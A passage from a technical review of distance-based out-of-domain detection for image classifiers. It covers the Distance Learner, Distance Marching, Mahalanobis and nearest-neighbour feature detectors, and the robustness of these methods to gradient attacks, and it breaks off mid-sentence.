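Chetan and Kwatra attacked models trained on the concentric spheres and the intertwined Swiss rolls, both with $m=50$ and $n=500$. They used projected gradient descent with 100 steps of length 0.005, and limited the Euclidean length of the total change to $\epsilon$. For the Distance Learner, each step increased

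$$f_{\text{true}}(x)-f_{\text{other}}(x),$$

the predicted distance to the input's own class minus the predicted distance to the other class. For the softmax models, each step increased the cross-entropy loss.

The comparison included the Standard Classifier and a Robust Classifier, which has the same architecture but uses adversarial training. For each training example, this method searches for 40 steps for the change of length at most $\eta$ that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the changed example.

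| Dataset | Training radii $\eta$ of the Robust Classifier | Decision rule of the Distance Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Concentric spheres | 0.05 and 0.08 | nearest class, with a tolerance of 0.14 |
| Swiss rolls | 0.11 and 0.18 | nearest class, no rejection |

Chetan and Kwatra give the accuracies only as plotted curves. They write that the Distance Learner outperformed the Standard Classifier "significantly" and performed about as well as the Robust Classifier. Concentric spheres with $m=25$ gave the same result. The Swiss roll model had the advantage of exact normal directions, calculated from the roll's formula.

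Matching the Robust Classifier is a modest result, because its training radii were small compared with the gaps between classes. On the spheres, the best possible radius is 0.15, and the Robust Classifier was trained against changes of at most 0.08. The two Swiss rolls come within about 0.76 of each other, so an exact nearest-class rule would withstand any change shorter than about 0.38. The largest training radius there was 0.18. Chetan and Kwatra report that larger values of $\eta$ made the Robust Classifier much worse.

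The paper suggests that the Distance Learner is more robust because it learns smoother and more meaningful boundaries, but the extra training points could also be responsible. It does not say whether the Standard Classifier was trained on the off-manifold points too. If it was not, a fairer comparison would train it on the same six million points, labelled only with their class. Any remaining advantage would then come from predicting distances.

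The paper also does not specify whether a rejected input counts as an error on the spheres. This matters because an attacker can push a valid input past the tolerance in any normal direction, whereas only one direction leads straight to the other sphere. If rejections count as errors, even exact distances would give 0% accuracy against the best attack at any radius above 0.14. If they don't, exact distances would give no errors below 0.16. Separate curves for correct, rejected and wrong answers would remove the ambiguity.

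### Could the attack have missed errors?

Accuracy measured under a gradient attack is only an upper bound on the true accuracy, since a better attack might find more errors. The sigmoid outputs are a specific reason for concern. On the inner sphere, the target for the outer class is the far label of 1.0. If the output there is 0.996, the sigmoid passes on only about 0.4% of any small change in its input $z$. The gradient of $f_{\text{other}}$ is then weak, although the attack needs it to find the direction of the other class.

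The predicted distance to the true class, by contrast, rises about equally fast in all 450 normal directions. The attack may therefore use much of its allowed change to move away from both spheres. If a point on the inner sphere moves 0.20 perpendicular to the spheres' subspace, it ends up 0.20 from the inner sphere and about 0.36 from the outer one, so the nearest class is still correct. Moving the same distance straight outwards would have made the nearest class wrong.

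In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid's output rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ exceeds about 17, which makes its computed gradient exactly 0. Scaling each step to a fixed length helps when the gradient is small, but not when it is zero. The cross-entropy loss can have the same problem when a softmax confidence rounds to 100%, so the effect does not necessarily favour the Distance Learner.

Some simple checks would show whether this happened:

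- Attack the values before the sigmoid by increasing $z_{\text{true}}-z_{\text{other}}$, and repeat the attack from several random starting points near each input.
- Move each test point straight towards the other sphere. This is the shortest route to the other class, and finding it needs no gradients.
- Look for accuracies above 50% at radii of 0.15 or more. No classifier can achieve this, so such a result would prove that the attack was too weak.

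The last check requires the radii to be in the spheres' original units. If the radii refer to the rescaled data, the limit of 0.15 has to be rescaled too.

### Testing the rejection rule

Even a perfect version of this attack would test only whether valid inputs can be altered to change their class. The failure that matters most for rejection is accepting an out-of-domain input, and the attack does not start from such inputs. The Swiss roll test did not use rejection.

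*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) distinguishes attacks that make valid inputs look out-of-domain to a detector from attacks that make out-of-domain inputs look valid. For a Distance Learner, the first kind would raise the smallest predicted distance and the second would lower it. Because an input needs to be accepted by only one class, an attacker using the second kind should try each class in turn.

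The test should use several kinds of out-of-domain inputs, at various distances from the manifolds, and report the share accepted at each attack radius. Synthetic data makes errors easy to identify, because a rule that uses exact distances rejects every input that starts more than $tol+\epsilon$ from all classes, even after an attack of radius $\epsilon$. For example, a point 0.25 from the inner sphere, in a direction perpendicular to the spheres' subspace, is about 0.39 from the outer one. A change of 0.10 leaves it at least 0.15 from both spheres, so a network with a tolerance of 0.14 should still reject it.

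Stoica and colleagues ran both attacks on detectors for a CIFAR-10 network, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table gives the AUROC averaged over six out-of-domain datasets.

| Detector | Valid inputs attacked | Out-of-domain inputs attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax confidence | 27.9% | 3.8% |
| GEN (based on entropy) | 26.0% | 3.5% |
| fDBD (distance to the decision boundaries) | 35.5% | 17.9% |
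| GEN with PRO | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| GEN with ROSS | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| fDBD with ROSS | 59.1% | 58.8% |

An AUROC of 3.8% means the detector nearly always scored the attacked out-of-domain images as more normal than real CIFAR-10 images. PRO, a defence that searches around each input for the least confident score, helped mainly against one of the two attacks. A detector tested only on attacked valid inputs could therefore seem much safer than it is.

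ROSS, the defence that Stoica and colleagues propose, scores 25 noisy copies of each input and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. It performed about equally well against both attacks, but only slightly better than chance. More noise also worsened detection when there was no attack. GEN with ROSS then had an AUROC of 84.7% at the noise level used here, compared with 91.2% at a quarter of that level.

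These attacks targeted the original scores, not ROSS. In a smaller test, an attack designed against ROSS did less damage than the ordinary attack. This is weak evidence of robustness. An attacker who knows about ROSS can still use the ordinary attack, so a well-designed attack should do at least as much damage.

A distance-based detector can fail completely when the attacker takes it into account. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested heavily altered CIFAR-10 images that the classifier still assigned to the intended class. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance between network features, set to reject 5% of valid images, caught all of them. When the attack added a small penalty on this distance, the detector caught none, and the attack still succeeded on at least 99% of images. A second detector, fitted to separate data, failed in the same way, so the attacker did not need to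 know the detector's exact parameters.

Feature-based detectors also do poorly against attacks that were not designed to evade them. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) ran ten attacks on four ImageNet classifiers and measured how well detectors could tell the attacked images from unchanged ones. Three detectors that rely on the geometry of network features, including nearest-neighbour distance, had AUROCs of only 55% to 63%, on average 26 to 28 points lower than for ordinary out-of-domain images. Their own detector, also called TriScore, combines three signals and reached 62% to 72%, but they report that it is not robust to an attacker who targets it.

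Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag adversarial images. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects to treating adversarial versions of valid inputs as out-of-domain. A rule based on exact distance would decide each case by how far the perturbation moves the input off its class manifold.

None of these studies tested a Distance Learner. A Distance Learner measures distance in input space rather than feature space, but nothing limits its slope, so it could fail in the same way. The certified AUROC of a 1-Lipschitz network would also cover attacks aimed at the detector.

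## Learning a distance field for images

The Distance Learner needs close neighbours to find the normal directions. Synthetic shapes can supply as many points as necessary, but photographs rarely have close neighbours. On a 20-dimensional manifold, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times as many examples, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

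Distance Marching, a method from 2026, mixes photographs with random noise and trains a network to predict how far each mixture is from the original photograph. It needs no neighbours. The method is designed to generate images, but the predicted distance can also be used as a score for rejecting inputs.

### Why nearest neighbours mislead

In *Distance Marching for Generative Modeling*, Wang, Mehta and colleagues (2026) mixed CIFAR-10 training images with Gaussian noise in varying proportions and looked up the training image nearest to each mixture. When the mixtures were almost pure noise, only about 85 of the 50,000 training images (0.17%) were ever the nearest neighbour. Eight images accounted for 92.8% of the matches, and a single grey, low-contrast image accounted for 62.2%. When the mixtures contained little noise, nearly every training image was the nearest neighbour of at least one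 mixture.

The squared distance between noise $x$ and an image $s$ shows why:

$$\|x-s\|^2=\|x\|^2-2\,x\cdot s+\|s\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every image and the second averages zero, so the nearest image is usually one with a small $\|s\|$. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, with mid-grey at 0. A photograph whose pixels have a typical magnitude of 0.5 has $\|s\|^2=768$, and a faint grey one with a typical magnitude of 0.1 has $\|s\|^2\approx31$. The second term has a standard deviation of only about 55 for the first photograph, far smaller than the difference of about 737 between the two values of $\|s\|^2$.

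In this example, the faint image is about 55.7 from the noise and the ordinary photograph about 62.0. Choosing the faint image shortens a distance label by only about 10%, but it harms the direction much more, because nearly all noisy inputs would then have the same few grey images as their targets. When Wang and colleagues matched each noisy input to the closest image in its training batch, the generated images turned greyish. The FID, which measures the gap between generated and real images, rose from 71.23 to 90.79 in a quick test on ImageNet.

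Faint images also distort the neighbourhoods of clean photographs. Two unrelated photographs with typical pixel values of 0.5 are about 39 apart, but each is only about 28 from the faint grey image. If most of a photograph's neighbours are faint, the differences that the Distance Learner feeds into PCA point in nearly the same direction, towards lower contrast. PCA would then reveal little about the other tangent directions.

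### Noisy images as training points

Random noise moves an image almost perpendicularly to its manifold when the codimension is high, which makes estimating the tangent directions unnecessary. The length of the noise is then a nearly correct distance label, provided the manifold is nearly flat over that length.

Wang and colleagues draw a training image $s$, noise $z$ with independent standard normal coordinates, and a number $t$ between 0 and 1. The training point is

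$$x=(1-t)\,z+t\,s,$$

and its distance from the image is $(1-t)\|z-s\|$. On CIFAR-10, $\|z-s\|$ ranges from about 50 to 80. At a value of 62, $t=0.9$ puts the training point 6.2 from the photograph. The training points cover the whole range from clean photographs to pure noise, so there is no outer edge like that of the Distance Learner's band.

However, mixing also fades the photograph, because it multiplies $s$ by $t$, and a slightly faded photograph is often still plausible. If $ts$ lies on the manifold too, the distance from $x$ to the manifold is at most $(1-t)\|z\|$, or about $55.4(1-t)$. The distance to the original photograph, about $62(1-t)$ in the example, is then at least 12% too large as a label.

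### Denoising as projection

Where $x$ has a unique nearest point $\pi(x)$ on the manifold, moving $x$ against the gradient of the exact distance, by a length equal to that distance, lands on that point:

$$\pi(x)=x-d(x)\,\nabla d(x).$$

In the earlier example, the step from the point $(0.9,\,1.2,\,0.2)$ to the circle of radius 1.3 reduces both the radius and the height by 0.2 and ends at $(0.78,\,1.04,\,0)$. For a noisy image, the corresponding step would remove the noise.

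The *one-step loss* trains a network to make this step. Let $u(x)$ be its distance output, $v(x)$ its direction output and $r_i=\|x_i-s_i\|$ the distance between a training point and its photograph. The loss is

$$L_{\text{OS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\|x_i-u(x_i)\,v(x_i)-s_i\|^2}{r_i^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. In low dimensions, $v$ is simply the gradient of $u$. For images, Wang and colleagues use a separate output for $v$, because training on a gradient requires second derivatives, which are expensive and unstable. Nothing then guarantees that $v$ is the gradient of $u$ or of any other function.

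A noisy image could have come from several photographs, and the best prediction under this loss is a weighted average of them. Each photograph's weight is its probability divided by $r^2+\epsilon$. If two equally likely photographs are at distances $r=10$ and $r=30$, the closer one gets about 90% of the weight. Without the denominator, each would get half. Removing the denominator raised the FID on CIFAR-10 from 2.23 to 3.88.

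The average is close to the nearest point on the manifold only if the likely photographs cluster around that point. On a unit circle, for example, points spread evenly over 0.3 radians on either side of the nearest point have an average 0.015 inside the circle. Wang and colleagues bound this error by roughly the curvature times the mean squared spread of the likely photographs. If the error shrinks faster than the distance as $x$ approaches the manifold, the step's relative error in length tends to zero and its direction approaches the correct one. When $x$ is close to pure noise, the likely photographs include most of the dataset, so a single step does not reach the manifold. Their experiments used 250 partial steps to generate an image.

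The one-step loss alone does not determine the distance. For any constant $C\ge0$, the function $\hat d=\sqrt{d^2+C}$ produces the same step, since

$$\hat d\,\nabla\hat d=\tfrac12\nabla(\hat d^{\,2})=\tfrac12\nabla(d^2+C)=d\,\nabla d.$$

The *directional eikonal loss* fixes the constant at a chosen value $c_0$ by giving the direction output its own target:

$$L_{\text{DE}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left\|v(x_i)-\frac{x_i-s_i}{\sqrt{r_i^2+c_0}}\right\|^2.$$

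Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. The distance output should then approximate the smoothed distance $\sqrt{r^2+c_0}$. On CIFAR-10, $c_0=4$, so a clean photograph should get an output of 2. For a rejection rule, a tolerance $tol$ on the distance $r$ would have to become a threshold of $\sqrt{tol^2+4}$ on the output.

Smoothing removes the crease in the exact distance at the manifold, but it also makes the output insensitive to small distances. A distance of 0.44 raises the output only from 2 to about 2.05. This hardly matters for photographs, because a distance of 0.44 corresponds to noise of about one grey level (out of 256) per pixel.

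### How accurate the predicted distances are

A network with more than 50 million parameters outputs the direction, while the part that predicts distance has only 10,177. The distance part uses two convolutional layers to compute features from small patches, averages those features over the whole image, and takes a weighted sum of the averages.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 25,600 mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and Gaussian noise, with $t$ spread evenly from 0 to 1. The distance output differed from the smoothed distance by 2.44% on average. The length of the full step, $\|u(x)v(x)\|$, differed from the unsmoothed distance by 6.92%. The predictions were systematically too small at large distances, which Wang and colleagues attribute to short distances having more weight in training.

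These percentages refer to the distance from the photograph used to make the mixture, not from the nearest point on the manifold. If faded photographs also lie on the manifold, a network that scores perfectly on this test overestimates the distance to the manifold by about 12% in the example above. Measuring that error directly requires data with a known manifold, such as the concentric spheres.

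Predicting this distance may also require little knowledge of what photographs look like, because the amount of noise nearly determines the distance. One can estimate the standard deviation of the noise from 3,072 independent values with a typical error of about 1.3%. *The Geometry of Noise* (2026) adds that when the codimension is large, the thin shells that different noise levels form around the data barely overlap, so one can infer the noise level from the input alone. The shells for noise levels that differ by 5% are about four standard deviations apart when there are 3,072 normal directions.

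The gradient of the distance output gives further reason for caution. If the distance output were accurate, its gradient would also supply the direction. Wang and colleagues compared this gradient with the direction output at 800 points, in planes fitted to 32 generation paths, and found an average angle of only 8.9° between them. But 99.4% of the variation along each path lay in one direction, so the test mainly confirms that the predicted distance falls as noise disappears. When they tried to generate images by following the gradient of the distance output alone, the results were unusable, which they attribute to the small size of the part that predicts distance.

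The distance was still useful as a stopping signal. On ImageNet, stopping generation once the predicted distance had risen for ten consecutive steps reduced the number of steps from 250 to an average of 175.8, and the FID rose only from 32.16 to 32.73.

Sparse data causes another difficulty, which would get worse as the network came closer to minimising the loss. The exact minimiser treats the training images as the only possible targets, so it would give a new, clean photograph a large distance because even the nearest training images are far away. A useful distance depends on the network filling the gaps between training images instead of minimising the loss exactly. Wang and colleagues leave open how networks generalise from a finite set of images to a continuous manifold.

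### Noise of an unfamiliar kind

The network trained only on Gaussian noise. To test it on other noise, Wang and colleagues started generation from pixel values drawn uniformly from an interval. The table also gives the standard deviation of each kind of noise.

| Starting noise | Standard deviation per pixel | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 2.23 |
| Uniform from −1.7 to 1.7 | 0.98 | 2.56 |
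| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.58 | 65.48 |

The shape of the noise distribution made little difference, but its size mattered a great deal. From the weaker noise, the network produced recognisable but faint images with little variety. This is probably because a training mixture with noise of 0.58 also contains a photograph at 42% contrast, while the uniform noise contains none, so the network responds as it would to a mixture with a very faint photograph.

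A comparison network trained by flow matching, a standard method for image generators, did worse. It mostly failed to produce meaningful images from the weaker noise, and its FID was 178.44. Injecting random noise during the first fifth of the steps improved Distance Marching's FID from 65.48 to 11.37.

The experiment is encouraging for the direction output, but it does not measure the distance error on uniform noise. The change in noise is also mild, because both kinds change each pixel independently, while blur, a scratch or an unrelated object changes neighbouring pixels together.

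### Detecting out-of-domain images

Wang and colleagues also used the distance output as an out-of-domain score, with CIFAR-10 as the in-domain data. They took the other methods' results from earlier publications. PixelCNN++ and GLOW estimate how probable an image is. IGEBM and Equilibrium Matching learn an *energy*, a number that should be low for realistic images. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | House numbers | Textures | Constant images | Average |
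|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 32% | 33% | 71% | 45% |
| GLOW | 24% | 27% | – | 26% |
| IGEBM | 63% | 48% | 39% | 50% |
| Equilibrium Matching | 55% | 49% | 100% | 68% |
| Distance Marching | 94% | 49% | 95% | 79% |

Distance Marching has the best average because it does well on two of the three datasets, but on textures it is no better than chance. The baselines are also weak for this purpose, and the comparison includes no classifier. The softmax confidence of Hein and colleagues' network reached 85% on house numbers, although that figure comes from a different experiment.

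The result on textures is unsurprising given the training points. Every off-manifold training point was a noisy CIFAR-10 photograph, whereas a texture image is clean but shows something outside the CIFAR-10 classes. Training never required a large output for such an image. If the network mainly measures noise, its output for a clean texture should be about as small as its output for a clean photograph of a ship.

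House numbers are clean too, so the 94% needs another explanation. If the part that predicts distance takes the image directly as input, each of its features covers only 5 × 5 pixels, and averaging discards their positions. It could then detect that house numbers and constant images are smoother than most CIFAR-10 photographs, even though it could not recognise a digit. Comparing its AUROC with that of a simple measure of smoothness, such as the average difference between neighbouring pixels, would test this explanation.

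The CIFAR-10 model predicts the distance to the manifold of all ten classes together, so it cannot classify an image. The ImageNet model takes a class label $y$ as a second input and learns a separate distance $u(x,y)$ for each class. A classifier could compute this distance for every label and apply the usual rejection rule.

Wang and colleagues did not test such a classifier, and their training may not suit it. With the label "cat", the network trains only on noisy images of cats, and no training example pairs that label with a dog and a large target distance. If the output mostly reflects noise, a clean picture of a dog would get a small distance whether the label was "cat" or "dog". The ImageNet distances are also measured in a compressed version of each image, made up of 4,096 numbers, rather than in pixels.

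### Using the noise level as a distance

Other researchers estimate the noise level directly and use it as an anomaly score. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and a common way to detect anomalies is to denoise an input with such a model and measure how far the result is from the original. This requires many evaluations of the network. Diffusion Time Estimation, the method introduced in *On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023), requires only one. It adds a random amount of noise to each training example and trains a network to predict that amount.

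The connection between noise level and distance is exact in a simple case. Suppose the data consist of one point at the origin of $\mathbb{R}^n$, and an input $x$ is that point plus Gaussian noise of unknown variance $\sigma^2$. If all variances are equally likely beforehand, their probability density given $x$ is

$$p(\sigma^2\mid x)\propto\sigma^{-n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

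The likelihood is largest at $\sigma^2=\|x\|^2/n$, so the distance from the point equals the most likely noise level times $\sqrt n$. For an input at distance 5.5 in 3,072 dimensions, the most likely noise level is about 0.1.

With many training examples, the nearest one dominates the calculation. *On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* uses the average squared distance to the $k$ nearest examples, which ranks inputs in the same order as a nearest-neighbour detector. The exact calculation therefore has the same problem with sparse data as that detector. A trained network may generalise between examples, and it does not have to search the dataset for each input.

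On a benchmark of 57 datasets, where methods trained only on normal examples, Diffusion Time Estimation had a higher average AUROC than every competing method except nearest neighbours. It also beat full denoising and was orders of magnitude faster. The benchmark's image datasets contain features from a pretrained network instead of pixels, so these results are not evidence about distance in pixel space.

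A related score is the size of the noise that a denoising network predicts. *Diffuse to Detect* (2025) adds one step of noise to data from unmanned aircraft, uses a network to predict that noise, and flags inputs when the squared length of the prediction is too large. *FirstDiff* (2026) applies a similar one-step method to time series and also uses the direction of the predicted noise.

An ideal denoiser shows why this can work. Suppose an input is a distance $\delta$ off a flat manifold, and the detector adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A denoiser that projects exactly onto the manifold attributes the whole displacement to noise. The squared length of its prediction, in units of $\sigma^2$, then averages

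$$(n-m)+\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

With 3,000 normal directions and $\sigma=0.1$, an input on the manifold gives a value of about 3,000, with a standard deviation of 77. An input at distance 3 gives about 3,900, so the two are easy to tell apart. But a real network may not project unfamiliar inputs correctly, and could leave a clean image of an unrelated object unchanged.

*Beyond Fixed Horizons* (2025) proposes measuring distance by the time a learned random process takes to turn an input into a sample from the data distribution. The method averages this time over several runs and classifies the input as an anomaly if the average exceeds a threshold.

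The network of Al-Jaff and colleagues moves an input to the manifold in one evaluation, but the only evidence that it learns a distance field comes from two half-moon curves in the plane. They suggest using the length of the move to detect out-of-domain inputs but do not test this. In one of their examples with handwritten digits, the network restored a damaged 9 as a 4. The restoration is wrong, but the distance may still be correct, since the damage may have brought the image closer to the 4s.

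*On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* also compared pixels with network features on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and VisA, an image dataset for anomaly detection. Denoising, Diffusion Time Estimation and nearest neighbours all worked better on features. Nearest neighbours involve no learned distance, so training a better distance network would not fully remove the disadvantage of pixels. The finding also fits the near-chance results of One Class Signed Distance Function on CIFAR-10.

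## Measuring distance in a network's features instead of in the input

Most distance-based detectors for images measure distance between features instead of pixels. They take an ordinary trained classifier, remove its last layer and keep the rest as an *encoder* $\phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its features. The encoder of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, turns the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image into 2,048 features.

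Training a classifier pulls images of one class together in feature space, even if their pixels differ widely. Feature distances therefore reflect differences in meaning better than pixel distances do, which barely distinguished cats from dogs. Measuring distance in feature space also requires no off-manifold points, so it doesn't need tangent directions, a manifold dimension or a band width. It works with networks that someone else has trained.

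### Distance to the class means

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced a score based on the Mahalanobis distance. In the version that researchers now use, one computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix for all $N$ training examples:

$$\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top.$$

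The squared distance from an input $x$ to class $c$ is

$$d_c(x)=\bigl(\phi(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\phi(x)-\mu_c\bigr),$$

and the detector rejects $x$ if the smallest $d_c(x)$ exceeds a threshold.

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features of a class vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 from the class mean gives a squared distance of $2^2/4=1$ along the first feature and $2^2/0.25=16$ along the second.

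The formula suits classes that form compact clusters of the same shape, so it relies on the encoder to turn each class into such a cluster. It would fail on the two concentric spheres if applied directly to the inputs, because both classes have their mean at the common centre.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that many encoders produce features poorly suited to the Mahalanobis distance. The lengths of the feature vectors varied much more than the distance's Gaussian model allows, and images with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they belonged to a class. A plain black image activates few neurons, so its feature vector is short and it often passed as valid. Faint grey photographs cause a similar problem for nearest neighbours in pixel space.

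Their remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. They tested it on 17 kinds of simple synthetic images, and a detector failed on a kind if it accepted at least 10% of those images. The original score failed on 5, 10 and 14 kinds with three encoders, while the rescaled score failed on none.

### Distance to the nearest training features

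*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It also scales the features to length 1, $z(x)=\phi(x)/\|\phi(x)\|$, and computes the distance to every training example. The score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest one:

$$r_k(x)=\|z(x)-z_{(k)}\|.$$

Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the nearest makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example.

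The detector needs far more memory than the Mahalanobis score. For ResNet-50 and the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet-1k, it has to store about 2.6 billion numbers, while the Mahalanobis score needs only a thousand class means and one matrix, about 6 million numbers.

### Training features to gather around prototypes

The encoder can also be trained with distance in mind. Each class gets a *prototype* $p_c$, a vector of length 1 in feature space, and training maximises the probability

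$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{e^{p_c\cdot z/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{p_k\cdot z/\tau}}$$

of the correct class, where $\tau$ sets how sharply the probability responds to differences in angle. This pulls the features of a class towards its own prototype and away from the others. A second loss can push the prototypes of different classes apart.

A single prototype suits a class whose images look alike, such as apples, better than one whose images vary a lot, so the method PALM gives each class several prototypes. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained PALM on CIFAR-100 with six prototypes per class. They found that 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes had practically merged, and that leopards and tigers were among the classes affected. Their own method chooses the number of prototypes for each class before training,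 by clustering features from another network and penalising extra clusters.

Tighter clusters do not always improve rejection. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) added a loss that pulls features towards their class centre. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose, but the average AUROC for out-of-domain images fell from 94.83% to 93.66%. The difference is small, and Ray trained the final scoring step on images of house numbers, which were also one of the three test sets.

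### What an encoder discards

A small feature distance does not show that two inputs are close. A projection that discards one coordinate is enough to see this:

- The encoder is $\phi(x_1,x_2)=x_1$.
- The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1000)$ both have the feature 1, so their feature distance is 0 although they are 1,000 apart.

No score computed from the features can tell these two inputs apart. If the first input is valid, any feature-based detector that accepts it must also accept the second. An exact distance field in input space would place the second input about 1,000 away from a class that lies near the first.

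In the other direction there is a guarantee. If $\phi$ never stretches distances by more than a factor $L$, then

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|\le L\,\|x-x_i\|.$$

If the encoder has Lipschitz constant $L$, an input whose features are at least $r$ from those of every training example is itself at least $r/L$ from every training example. As with a 1-Lipschitz network, this guarantees a minimum distance for rejected inputs, but accepted inputs may also be far from the training examples. Nothing keeps $L$ small in an ordinary encoder, so $r/L$ may be tiny.

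Real encoders discard far more than one coordinate. ResNet-50 is affine on small regions of its input space, so at almost every image there are at least $150{,}528-2{,}048=148{,}480$ independent directions in which a small enough change leaves the features unchanged. Some of this loss is useful, because an encoder that ignores lighting will accept the oddly lit cat that pixel distance rejects. The loss is harmful when an out-of-domain input differs from a class mainly in directions the encoder ignores.

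### Training on a single domain

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue that this harm is likely when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope images of tissue. Every class then shares the features that mark an image as a microscope image, so these features do not help predict the class.

Training a linear encoder can produce the projection above. Suppose that $x_2$ is 0 for every training input and that the sign of $x_1$ gives the class. A weight on $x_2$ then never changes a prediction during training, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks it towards zero. As a result, an input from another domain with a large $x_2$ gets the features of an ordinary training input.

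*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that the features of an idealised learner, which keeps only the information it needs for the labels, contain no information about the domain. Real networks only approach this ideal.

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on eight datasets: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. They trained on about two thirds of the classes in each dataset. The out-of-domain inputs were images of the *held-out classes* from the same domain and *foreign images* from other domains, including digits, house numbers, textures, scenes and chest X-rays.

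The effective rank measures how many directions the features use. It equals 10 if the features vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the rest. After ordinary training, the features had an effective rank close to the number of training classes on six of the eight datasets. For colon tissue, which had six classes, it was 5.2, although a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. The exceptions were rocks (308) and waste (79), because images within their classes vary a lot.

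The clearest evidence comes from DINOv2, a network trained without class labels on images from many domains. With a threshold that caught 95% of the foreign images, the Mahalanobis score on its original features wrongly rejected 1.09% of valid inputs. After ordinary supervised training on the single-domain datasets, the same type of network wrongly rejected 22.30%. The extra training helped with the held-out classes, lowering wrong rejections from 81.21% to 68.30%, which is still very high.

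The effective rank does not predict how badly detection fails on a particular dataset. With ResNet-50 and the Mahalanobis score, the wrongly rejected share for foreign images was 12.67% for colon tissue and 52.22% for food, although both datasets had an effective rank close to their number of classes.

The networks also do not erase all information about the domain. In 28 of 30 training splits on the six datasets with low rank, foreign images had more feature variation outside the main directions than valid images did. The Mahalanobis score magnifies small deviations outside the main directions, which may be why it did better than nearest neighbours in these tests. However, practical versions add a constant to $\Sigma$ to make it invertible, which limits the magnification.

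### Teaching the encoder to keep more directions

The repair that Yang and colleagues propose, Teacher-Guided Training, uses DINOv2 as a teacher while another network learns to classify:

1. Compute the teacher's features $u(x)$ for the training images, their overall mean $\mu$ and the mean for each class.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class means. With $P$ as the projection onto those directions, what remains is $u_{\text{dom}}(x)=(I-P)(u(x)-\mu)$.
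3. Add a small extra network $h$ that predicts $u_{\text{dom}}(x)$ from the student's features $\phi(x)$.
4. Train the student on the usual classification loss plus $\lambda\bigl(1-\cos(h(\phi(x)),u_{\text{dom}}(x))\bigr)$.
5. Discard the teacher and $h$ after training, and compute distances from the student's features as before.

The table gives the average share of valid inputs, over the eight datasets, that a ResNet-50 wrongly rejected when the threshold was set to reject 95% of the out-of-domain inputs. This reverses the usual FPR95, which fixes the share of valid inputs accepted at 95%.

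| Score | Foreign images: ordinary training | Foreign images: with teacher | Held-out classes: ordinary training | Held-out classes: with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
| Nearest neighbours | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| Softmax confidence | 51.31% | 42.18% | 73.01% | 66.72% |

Classification accuracy also rose on average, although it fell by 4.1 percentage points for yoga poses. When the student was itself a DINOv2 network, the gain almost disappeared, with the Mahalanobis figure for foreign images falling only from 22.30% to 21.46%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher adds little in this case.

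It is not obvious why the repair works. Subtracting $\mu$ removes whatever all the training images have in common, so the student never sees an example of a change of domain. It learns the directions in which images of the same class differ, and out-of-domain images apparently stand out in those directions too.

If the only goal is to detect foreign images, the unmodified teacher is much better than any repaired student. A system that can run both networks could use the teacher to detect foreign images and the student for the rest. Neither network handles held-out classes well, and Yang and colleagues call that problem largely unsolved.

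A network trained on many domains may keep more of the useful feature directions. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür et al., 2025) splits the features into a part that strongly affects the classifier's output and a part that hardly affects it. The second part separated valid from out-of-domain images better than the full features did, because training for classification had changed it little. For out-of-domain images that resemble the training data, some methods did better with only the first part.

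### Results on standard image benchmarks

Across 44 ImageNet encoders, Müller and Hein found that scaling the features to length 1 lowered the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The choice of encoder mattered even more, with the rescaled score's FPR95 ranging from 17.7% to 52.5%.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) improved the score by using the distances to all classes. A valid image is usually close to one class and far from the others, whereas an out-of-domain image tends to be at similar distances from many classes. Suppose two images have squared distances of (4, 20, 20, 20) and (4, 6, 6, 6) to four classes. Their nearest-class scores are equal, but the variances of their squared distances are 48 and 0.75, so the second image is more likely to be out-of-domain.

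MahaVar subtracts a multiple of this variance from the smallest distance, and one has to choose the multiple using out-of-domain examples. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, remove that choice with a score called VarRatio:

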